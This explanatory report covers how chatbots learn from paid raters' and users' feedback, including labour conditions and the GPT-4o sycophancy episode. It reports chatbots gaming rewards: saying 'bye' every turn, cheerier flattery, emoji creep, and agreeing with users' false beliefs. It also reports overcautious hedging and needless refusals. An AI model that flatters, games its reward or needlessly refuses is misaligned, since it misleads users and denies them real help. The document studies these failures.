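The assertive answers contained the most errors, but raters reported the fewest in them. Raters reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. The researchers acknowledged that they were not strictly unbiased, since they were testing their own hypothesis. But the differences are large, and the raters had been told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia.

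Inattention does not seem to explain the result. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer written for a different prompt, and raters scored it lower than the genuine one more than 97% of the time. The raters also reported more factual errors in the swapped answers, although putting a statement under the wrong question does not make it false. The researchers suspected that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their specific judgements.

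Raters also preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive. Answers that raters found more assertive tended to get higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but it is hard to say whether sounding confident raised the scores or whether raters found answers more confident because they liked them. There was some evidence that training with RLHF amplifies assertiveness. Llama 2, which Meta had trained this way, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers raters scored equally highly. Hosking and colleagues called this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

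Today's chatbots make different errors from the 2023 models in this experiment, so its percentages may no longer hold. Still, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated in 2026, Lambert warns developers that raters prefer long answers and certain kinds of formatting, and that the opening of an answer influences their choice too much (prefix bias). He thinks the biases toward length and formatting are easier to detect and correct than subtler problems such as sycophancy.

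Raters also make mistakes when their instructions are unclear. In early versions of Anthropic's harmlessness task, raters had to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then choose its least harmful reply. Some found this confusing and chose the wrong reply. Such errors are easier to fix than raters' preference for confident prose, because the developer can rewrite the instructions, as OpenAI repeatedly did for InstructGPT.

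Fatigue is probably another cause of errors, since checking a fact takes more effort than noticing a refusal. Bai and colleagues also noticed that paying per task encouraged raters to have quicker conversations, and found it easier to get very high-quality work from people paid by the hour.

Raters might also hand their work to a chatbot. The developer would then record a model's judgement as a person's, and any bias that the chatbot shared with the model being trained could go unnoticed. Outsiders are unlikely to find out how often this happens. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and says that as of 2026 nobody has released an open model with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

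### Vendors and specialists

Many developers buy judgements from vendors, which recruit and manage the raters. Lambert describes a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000 and lasting six weeks. The developer and vendor first agree on long instructions that set out priorities and awkward cases. The vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches. The developer uses the early batches to clear up misunderstandings and expects to discard more of them than of the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Developers have to book judgements about mathematics or code weeks in advance, because qualified raters are scarce.

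Vendors increasingly recruit specialists. 凤凰网's article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") gives one explanation. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception because models could learn by trial and error from automatic tests. Few other professions have such tests, so AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields.

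The article follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former content marketer who had lost work to AI. An AI interviewer assessed her for Mercor, a vendor that has supplied both OpenAI and Anthropic, and she agreed to install monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who were writing prompts, ideal answers and lists of what made the answers ideal. Each task took hours, and nobody told her whose model she was training. The project was paused two days after she started and soon cancelled. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and the first meeting was 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

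This workforce is large. Mercor claims that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. Surge AI, whose customers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, has hundreds of thousands of gig workers, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on specialists' pay from Dagens PS.

Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports some of the highest advertised rates. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises research by Julián Posada of Yale University comparing the rates Scale AI's Outlier platform advertises in different countries.

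| Work | Hourly rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyers | $400 | PYMNTS |
| Doctors, through Mercor | $110 to $250 | Dagens PS |
| Doctors in the US, through Outlier | Up to $180 | Infobae |
| Lawyers, through Mercor | $60 to $150 | Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Dagens PS, from Mercor's summary of job-site data |
| Work in Swahili in Tanzania, through Outlier | Up to $12.50 | Infobae |
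| Work in Tagalog in the Philippines, through Outlier | Up to $7.50 | Infobae |

All of these rates except the average are advertised rates, and workers may earn less. Dagens PS cites a company that promised €26 an hour or more for labelling data in Swedish, while workers reported getting as little as €3. Rates can also fall from one project to the next. Infobae describes a designer who earned $21 an hour labelling videos for Meta until the project ended, and saw the same work reappear days later under another name at $16.

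### Conditions and disputes

Higher pay has not given specialists much more control over their work. Posada reports that Outlier's terms let it delay payments during an investigation and close an account immediately for any reason, and that Scale AI's older platform, Remotasks, used the same wording in 2021. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay when she took longer, and tripled the number of people on the project.

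Several disputes have reached courts or regulators. In California, Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, but denied breaking the law. As of 17 November 2026, the judge had not ruled on final approval. In Texas, a lawsuit accuses Mercor of wrongly treating doctors, lawyers and engineers as independent contractors while setting their rates, controlling their hours and monitoring their screens. In Europe, the privacy group noyb is supporting five Outlier workers in complaints against Scale AI in four countries. According to Clubic's *IA : des travailleurs de l'ombre portent plainte*, the workers had 20 minutes for a task such as ranking answers, and their pay of $20 an hour was halved if they took longer.

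Some of the strongest criticism comes from organisations campaigning for the workers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the US union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes problems including low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear evaluation standards. But of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered an anonymous survey, 17 agreed that OpenAI had paid them fairly, and all 19 were glad to have done the work. Fewer than half of the contractors replied, though, and they had worked closely with the researchers in a small team, unlike raters on a project of several hundred people for an unnamed client.

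These accounts give a reason to worry about accuracy, though they do not measure how well people judge under such conditions. Hosking and colleagues' raters missed most factual errors even though they faced no penalty for taking too long. A rater who loses half her pay after 20 minutes has even less reason to look up a doubtful claim.

### Standing in for users

The main advantage of paid raters is the control they give a developer. The developer can define a good answer in writing and correct raters who misunderstand. It can have several raters judge the same answers to find out where the standard is unclear, and it can request judgements about situations that users seldom report. For example, Anthropic collected 42,000 comparisons of harmful replies by asking people to provoke them. Users who actually want harmful advice are unlikely to complain when they get it.

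The main objection to relying on paid raters is that they may not resemble the users they stand in for. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this. Their raters had to guess what a customer had meant by a prompt, and could not see where the answer would appear. Of those who answered the survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. The customers were not representative either. For most of the project, OpenAI selected them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which skewed the group towards the company's networks. Hiring specialists solves only part of the problem. A lawyer is more likely than a general rater to notice that legal advice is wrong, but may be less likely to notice that a tenant facing eviction wouldn't understand it.

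Written standards can also widen the gap between raters and users. OpenAI told its raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, which is sensible for a model that makes things up. But InstructGPT learned to hedge even when the answer was obvious, and the researchers suspected that this instruction was partly responsible. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The raters may have applied the guideline as OpenAI intended, but a user who wanted an answer would probably have rated this one poorly.

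## How do developers learn from ordinary users?

Conversations with a chatbot contain signs of whether its answers helped, and developers could learn from these to narrow the gap between raters and users. But very few users rate anything, those who do are not typical, and it is often unclear what they were reacting to. The most detailed public evidence comes from two reports by Meta researchers, who ran their tests on real users, and from academic experiments with logged conversations.

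### What users leave behind

Users give some feedback deliberately, by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, adding an emoji, writing a comment or choosing between two answers shown side by side. They also give feedback through their ordinary use of the chatbot, which researchers often call implicit feedback. A user might ask for another answer, keep chatting, come back the next day, or reply in a way that makes clear what was wrong.

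| Signal | What it may mean | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The answer was good or bad | It gives no reason |
| Emoji reaction, such as a heart | The user liked the answer or its tone | People often leave one to end a friendly conversation |
| Choice between two answers | One answer suited the user better | Both answers may be bad |
| Asking for another answer | The first answer failed | The user may only want variety |
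| Continuing the conversation | The answer was interesting or useful | The user may be trying to correct it |
| Returning on a later day | The chatbot is useful in general | Nobody can trace the return to one answer |
| The next message | It may contain a specific correction | It may be about something else |

Thumbs and hearts rate a single answer, but the Bradley-Terry formula compares two. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters. They took Anthropic's comparisons of helpful replies, randomly discarded one reply from each pair, and labelled the other good if the rater had chosen it and bad if not. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at predicting raters' choices than one trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. The lack of a second answer may therefore not be a serious obstacle. However, paid raters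 had judged every pair in this test, whereas users choose which answers to rate.

Users of Meta's chatbot give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, but there are enough users for Han and colleagues to have collected 100,000 hearts. The harder problem is that users choose what to rate, and hearts clustered in conversations where people were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or getting help with personal writing. Suppose companionship chats make up 10% of messages, and 0.6% of those messages get hearts, compared with 0.044% of all others. The overall rate would still be about 0.1%, but 60% of the hearts would come from companionship chats. Collecting more hearts would not correct the imbalance, because they would come from the same kinds of conversation.

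BlenderBot 3x, which Xu and colleagues presented in 2023, was an early public attempt to learn from users. According to Han and colleagues, the project used people's feedback on an open-ended chatbot, including optional written criticism, to fine-tune the model and correct poor replies. In their own work, Han and colleagues take the reactions that people leave in passing while using a commercial product and turn them into a reward.

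### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test that link, they checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose rate of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds.

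These links are weak. Odds 8% higher would raise a 50% chance of staying to about 52%, and 10 percentage points is a very large increase when only 0.1% of messages get a heart. The researchers allowed for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but people who enjoy chatbots may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return. The result gives little reason to think that training a chatbot to earn hearts would keep more people using it.

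The classifier that predicted hearts read up to ten turns of conversation and the answer itself. The researchers tested it on 5,000 conversations more recent than its training data. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, even though some users had left hearts for answers they thought correct. The researchers therefore expected it to be useful only for improving tone and style.

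The classifier was very good at predicting how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. For each of ten earlier versions, none of them trained to earn hearts, the researchers averaged the classifier's scores for answers to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in live A/B tests. A developer could use such a classifier to spot an unpopular update before releasing it. Han and colleagues recommend this only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the classifier's scores mostly reflect how positive an answer's tone is.

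They then ran a live test of their three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in the weight on hearts. They randomly assigned each user to one version and collected at least a million prompts per version.

| | Weight of 0 | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
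| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to about 1,100 or 1,280. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 19%, compared with 19% to 37% for the larger one. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers treated every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many of them.

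Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but only the gaps between scores are meaningful, so the drops of 0.07 and 0.25 points are more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these drops correspond to a rater preferring the original version's answer about 52% and 56% of the time. By this rough estimate, the heaviest weight on hearts made the chatbot noticeably but not drastically less helpful.

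The clearest change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, though they stayed about the same length. When one user expressed gratitude, the original model simply wished them a wonderful day, while a version trained on hearts wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people had already been leaving most of them.

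The spread of "bye" shows how a reward model can reward a sign of a good conversation rather than what made it good. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The classifier learned this association, which taught the chatbot to say goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies. With the heaviest weight on hearts, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye on every turn, for example to a user typing gibberish. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score, but left this for later work.

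The live test measured hearts but did not establish whether people got better help or were more likely to come back. A chatbot that keeps ending conversations may get more hearts while becoming less useful.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer effort at Meta, in which researchers developed 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The characters are meant more to be good company than to answer questions, so the researchers judged the model by the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average proportion of a test period in which people engaged with the characters, and depth is how much people engaged, among those who engaged at all.

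Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. The researchers tested each of the later versions for a week on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Users contributed mainly by supplying conversations. After each release, the researchers sampled recent chats, filtered out unsafe material and identifying details, and removed near-duplicates. They also limited each character to 3% of the sample so a few popular ones would not dominate. Trained annotators then ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were and rewrote poor ones. The reward model trained on these rankings provided the main reward for training the next version.

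Prompts from recent conversations were more useful for training than older ones. The researchers trained two copies of the same starting model, one with prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other with prompts from conversations with older versions. The recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth in a live test. Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on rankings up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in that month's batch, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches, where guessing would have given 50%.

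Feedback does not account for all of the rise in engagement. For example, letting characters draw pictures on request added 1.7% to breadth by itself. A model tuned for conversation can also get worse at other tasks. The last version before the launch scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, down from 68.0% for the model it was based on, and 66.6% on a programming test, down from 86.0%. The researchers wanted the model to remain competent at such tasks but did not aim for the best possible scores.

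### The version that went wrong

Version 12 was the only launch that failed. Before releasing a version, the researchers used reward models to compare its replies with those of the previous one. A reward model trained on conversations from the public rated version 12's replies better in 70.7% of cases, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. But a reward model trained on conversations from internal testing rated version 12's replies better in only 43.7% of cases. When real users tried it, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

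Nie and colleagues diagnosed over-optimisation. The training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that one reward model scored highly despite having little basis for judging them. Emoji use also rose sharply around this version, and the researchers reversed the increase in later versions by changing the annotators' guidelines and the training data. They now treat a large disagreement between the two reward models as a warning, and try to keep a new version's win rate below 65%, ideally around 60%.

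The 65% limit is a sensible precaution, but it is based on a single failure in eight launches. Version 12 does not prove that users' clicks misdirected the chatbot's training, because annotators' rankings were the main reward. It does show that an unusually good score before release can be a bad sign, and that a second reward model trained on different conversations can help reveal the problem.

### Why clicks make a poor target

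Nie and colleagues also tried to learn directly from users' behavior by training models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, thumbs up or thumbs down, or write a comment. Two of these predictions, continuing and thumbs up, tended to agree with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. But the researchers decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning because of four biases.

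One problem with users' ratings is their timing. When a chatbot asks what the user means before answering, people often leave the question unrated and give a thumbs up to the answer that follows. Training a model on these ratings teaches it to favor long answers over clarifying questions, even if the question made the good answer possible.

People also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. Han and colleagues' chatbot learned to say goodbye from this pattern, and Nie and colleagues connect it with the flattery that OpenAI found in ChatGPT after the 2025 update to GPT-4o.

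Another bias comes from differences between kinds of conversation. The balance of positive and negative clicks differs between romantic role-play and requests for images, so a model can predict clicks fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without considering the quality of the reply. If it relied entirely on this shortcut, it would give every reply to the same message the same score, and the chatbot could learn nothing from the scores.

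Finally, a user's reaction to one message may reflect the messages before it. Someone who has been enjoying a conversation may give a thumbs up to a mediocre reply. The prediction models gave too much weight to signs that the user was already happy and too little to the reply itself.

These observations come from a small study, and Nie and colleagues do not say how large each effect was. The findings are still plausible, partly because Han and colleagues independently found the link between goodbyes and hearts in another Meta product.

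Nie and colleagues still used the two predictions in a more limited way. For each prompt, a model wrote several candidate replies, and they ranked these mainly by the annotators' reward model, with the predicted clicks as additional scores. If the best candidate scored highly enough, they used it for fine-tuning. This method, called rejection sampling, is a form of best-of-N used during training. It is safer than reinforcement learning on clicks because it can choose only among replies that a model already writes, but it can still lead to reward hacking. Han and colleagues used a similar method, and their chatbot still learned to say "bye". The weight a developer gives to clicks and the number of training rounds probably matter as much as the method.

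Annotators' judgements are noisy too, particularly on subjective questions such as whether a reply is engaging. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. Training on their judgements improved a reward model's accuracy by about 4 percentage points on pairs where all three agreed, but by little more than 1 point at best when the test used a single annotator's judgement. Developers who check a reward model against one opinion per pair could miss most of its improvement. But they can tell annotators to judge only the latest reply, which they cannot ask of users.

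Chatbots could pick up bad habits even if users' ratings were perfect, because they tend to imitate the style of earlier messages in a conversation, and conversations with users contain the habits of earlier versions of the chatbot. Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emoji could not earn reward. The average number of emoji still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers now clean up the conversations they use as prompts as well as correcting the reward model.

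### Learning from the next message

A message like "that's the wrong year" gives a developer far more information than a thumbs down. Users make such corrections in the course of a conversation, so developers don't have to interrupt them to ask for a rating. But a user's next message may also be a new question, a change of mind or a mistake by the user.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied users' follow-up messages in two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. They tested whether a model learns more from the content of these messages, such as a request for clarification, than from only whether the reaction was positive or negative. Using the content improved results on MT-Bench, a set of short, human-written test questions, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. They concluded that follow-up messages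 are useful for understanding users but noisy as a basis for training.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use the whole message without turning it into a rating. It relies on the fact that chatbots are often able to correct an answer once they have seen a complaint. The researchers give the model the original request together with the user's later message, and calculate how likely it would now be to write each word of its original answer. They compare this with the probability of the same word without the later message:

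signal for a word = log(probability with the later message / probability without it)

Training makes a word more likely if the signal is positive and less likely if it is negative. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for YES or NO only. Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 60%, but gives it only 5% after seeing the complaint. The signal for the comma is log(0.05/0.6), about −2.5, so training strongly discourages it. If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 70% to 90%, its signal is about +0.25, and training encourages it slightly. Unlike a thumbs down, a single complaint can therefore correct part of an answer and leave the rest alone.

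An irrelevant message should have little effect. When a user asked for an email to a colleague and then asked for 27 times 4, the signal was close to zero for every word of the email. The researchers also show that, under idealised assumptions about how people respond and how the model interprets them, the method increases an answer's value to the user who wrote the message. Real users will often break those assumptions, so the experiments are more informative than this result.

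For the main experiment, the researchers took 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection from WildChat that favours conversations in which users expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. These contained about 50,000 answers followed by another message from the user. The researchers trained several open models on them, including versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter version on the same number of conversations chosen at random from WildChat.

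| Test | 8B model before | 8B, selected conversations | 8B, random conversations | 4B model before | 4B, selected conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Hard mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
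| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

The 8-billion-parameter model improved on every test after training on the selected conversations. The smaller model made the largest single gain, on general requests, but got worse at mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the method works best when a model can reliably understand what the user is complaining about. When trained on random conversations instead, the larger model still improved slightly at following instructions but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

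The original answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but imitation alone doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers trained the smaller model to imitate those answers directly, its score for general requests fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the users' messages must have contributed something. Most of the gains are modest, though, and they came from selecting about 3% of the conversations in WildChat.

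This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' mixed results. The two groups used different methods and tests, and both found that the benefit depends on the task. Together, their results suggest that follow-up messages can help, but developers have to be selective about which ones they use.

### Deciding what a complaint should teach

A user's feedback may apply to everyone or only to that user. If someone corrects a wrong date, the chatbot should give the right date to all users. But if someone asks for a cooking analogy, the chatbot should not start using cooking analogies in every explanation.

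Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, divide users' messages into separate comments and sort them. A comment is a fix if an answer that ignored it could not fully satisfy the original request, and an optional refinement if the answer still could. The model is not trained on comments that are unclear, contradict the request or raise a new subject. In their example, correcting a fact and enforcing a length limit are fixes, asking for a kitchen analogy is a refinement, and asking for an unrelated poem is neither.

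When Qwen3-8B sorted comments from real users, it labeled 19% as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as containing nothing to learn from. If its sorting was roughly right, only the fixes, about a fifth of the comments, justified changing how the chatbot answers by default.

Li and colleagues train two add-ons to the model, one on each kind of comment. The first, trained on the fixes with a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, writes the answer. The second, trained on the refinements, reads the finished answer and either leaves it alone or suggests a change. In the tests, the suggestions altered fewer than one answer in five.

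They tried this on a model with 14 billion parameters, using 15,000 examples of feedback from real conversations. Its score rose by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, while its knowledge and reasoning barely changed. When they used both kinds of comment to train a single add-on, the model scored about 2 points lower on each test. Learning when to leave an answer alone mattered even more. Without examples of this, the model's IFEval score fell to 57.6, about 8 points below its starting score, possibly because its changes broke instructions it had already followed.

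Their comparison of real and simulated users also helps in judging other research. They had another model check whether the first comment on each task was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated users' comments met all three conditions in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for real users. The gap was almost as wide after they adjusted for differences in the tasks.

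Results from simulated users may therefore be too optimistic. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for example, trained a model to suit a user, simulated by another model, who liked short, casual answers. After 50 messages, an AI judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's over 85% of the time. Real people may give less consistent hints about what they like.

The same caution applies to *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026), which adapts answers to one person without retraining the chatbot. The method records how the model's internal activity changes when a user asks for a revision, averages these changes over several conversations, and adds the average when the model answers that user's next question. With 40 simulated users, the best version earned a rating equivalent to beating the ordinary model about 80% of the time. If this works with real people, a chatbot could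 adapt to one person's preferences without changing anyone else's answers. It would not correct a false belief that the user and the chatbot share.

### Polite thanks and bad-faith ratings

People often thank a chatbot for trying when it has failed. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a small model treats such thanks as praise. Each simulated day, the model worked on shopping tasks in an artificial online store. Each night, it trained on the attempts that a second model had judged successful from the shopper's reaction.

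In one experiment, this second model mistook some polite farewells for approval. After a failed search for a pair of loafers, the simulated shopper said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the second model gave the attempt full marks. Three of the five shopping models practically stopped buying anything after learning from one to three such failures on the first night. Across 97 two-week runs, models tended to end up worse when failures made up a larger share of the examples they learned from (correlation −0.81).

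Kongsilp then had the second model first check whether the shopper had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the next five shopping models did nearly as well as models that learned from the true outcomes. But by day 60 they had lost most of their gains, even though their lessons included few failures. There may have been too few lessons to maintain what they had learned.

These models had only 0.6 billion parameters, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers himself, so a large commercial chatbot would probably not collapse after a few misplaced thanks. Real chatbots still face the underlying problem, because users may thank them without knowing that the answer was wrong. In another of Kongsilp's tests, simulated customers could not see whether an agent had changed their booking or order. The second model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures that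 the customers had thanked the agent for.

Some users also give feedback in bad faith, rewarding answers that a chatbot should not give. Han and colleagues kept such ratings in their data and used a separate safety score to counteract them. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot by itself tell honest corrections from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Consent and refusal

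Users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button are deliberately giving feedback, but most people who correct a chatbot are only trying to get a better answer. They may not expect the correction to change the model for others. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that developers who learn from such messages need to be open about it and obtain consent.

At OpenAI, a rating overrides the opt-out from training, so a user who wants to keep a conversation out of training has to opt out and also avoid rating any answer in it. With either ChatGPT or Claude, a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down shares the conversation along with the rating, including anything private in it.

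Han and colleagues analysed conversations at Meta under the product's terms of service, after removing identifying details and with approval from an internal review board. Nie and colleagues used automatic checks to remove such details before annotators saw any chats. These steps protect privacy to some extent, but they are different from asking each person for permission to use a conversation.

Training on a user's own device would avoid sending the conversation to a company. That is one reason Kongsilp studied such small models, which can run on a phone or laptop. But each model would learn from only one person's reactions, so a few misleading reactions could do more damage than they would among millions.

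## Why do people's ratings reward agreement?

People often rate an answer higher when it takes their side, so a chatbot trained on ratings can learn to flatter them. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case. It is less clear how much ratings contribute to sycophancy in general, because models already show a good deal of it before developers train them on preferences.

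### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

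OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer one, dated 2 May, it said the update had combined the new reward based on users' clicks with changes meant to make better use of fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

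OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiment in which it removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

The warnings before the launch were weak. Automatic tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good. Some of the expert testers with misgivings were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made this work part of its pre-launch checks. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

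OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat faults in a model's personality or reliability as grounds for blocking a launch. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, give long-term satisfaction much more weight, and offer users a choice of default personalities. One of its main lessons was that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

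### How two harmless changes can add up

An invented example shows how changes that look acceptable separately can fail in combination. Suppose a user states a false belief and the chatbot can either correct it or agree. The primary reward scores the correction 0.4 points higher, while a reward based on users' clicks scores the agreement 1.0 point higher. If the clicks have a weight of w and the primary reward has the remaining 1 − w, the correction leads by

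0.4 × (1 − w) − 1.0 × w = 0.4 − 1.4w

This lead disappears at w = 0.29, and with any larger weight the chatbot gets more reward by agreeing. The table shows the result of training a chatbot that starts out equally likely to agree or not, if training reaches its ideal solution.

| Weight on clicks (w) | Correction's lead | How often the chatbot corrects, β = 1 | How often the chatbot corrects, β = 0.1 |
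|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.1 | +0.26 | 56% | 93% |
| 0.2 | +0.12 | 53% | 77% |
| 0.3 | −0.02 | just under 50% | 45% |
| 0.4 | −0.16 | 46% | 17% |

With β = 0.1, raising the weight on clicks from 0 to 0.2 would leave a chatbot that still corrected the user 77% of the time. Raising the weight again, to 0.4, would reduce this to 17%. A developer who tested each change alone might approve both. With β = 1, the same two changes would have a much smaller effect.

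### When training makes agreement more common

Real chatbots can agree or disagree in countless ways, and some of these score much better than others. Shapira and colleagues worked out what happens in this case, again assuming that training reaches its ideal solution. Let A equal 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Then

change in the probability of agreeing = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

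where both the covariance and the average are over the answers the starting model would give. (In the paper, β stands for the inverse of the KL penalty's strength, so the exponent there is βr.) A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher exp(r/β), on average, than correcting ones.

This is different from having a higher reward on average, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 0.5. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score 0 and the most charming 10% score 2, for an average of 0.2. If the starting model agrees half the time, light training with β = 2 lowers that share to 48%. With β = 0.5 the share rises to 70%, and with β = 0.1 practically every answer agrees. A developer who tested only the lightly trained version would conclude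 that the reward discouraged flattery.

Shapira and colleagues find that the effect almost vanishes when the starting model is confident of the right answer whatever the user says. Such a model rarely agrees with a mistaken user, so training has little agreement to reinforce.

They then traced the reward back to raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters well, the average reward favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer is above zero. A majority of raters leaning towards agreement doesn't guarantee this. For example, raters might choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where it is absurd. The log-odds are about +0.20 for each of the nine pairs and −2.94 for the tenth. The average is −0.11, so the reward would slightly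 favour correction. Raters' strong rejection of absurd answers can therefore offset a slight preference for agreement elsewhere, as long as they see enough of these answers and recognise them as absurd.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They used factual questions on which a simulated user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored all 128. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

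They also tested whether this predicted the chatbot's behaviour. As N grew, best-of-N chose agreeing answers more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the rest. This is good evidence for the mechanism. However, the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, and those that commercial developers use may behave differently. Separately, across all the prompts, the chatbot agreed with users' mistakes more often after PPO training than before.

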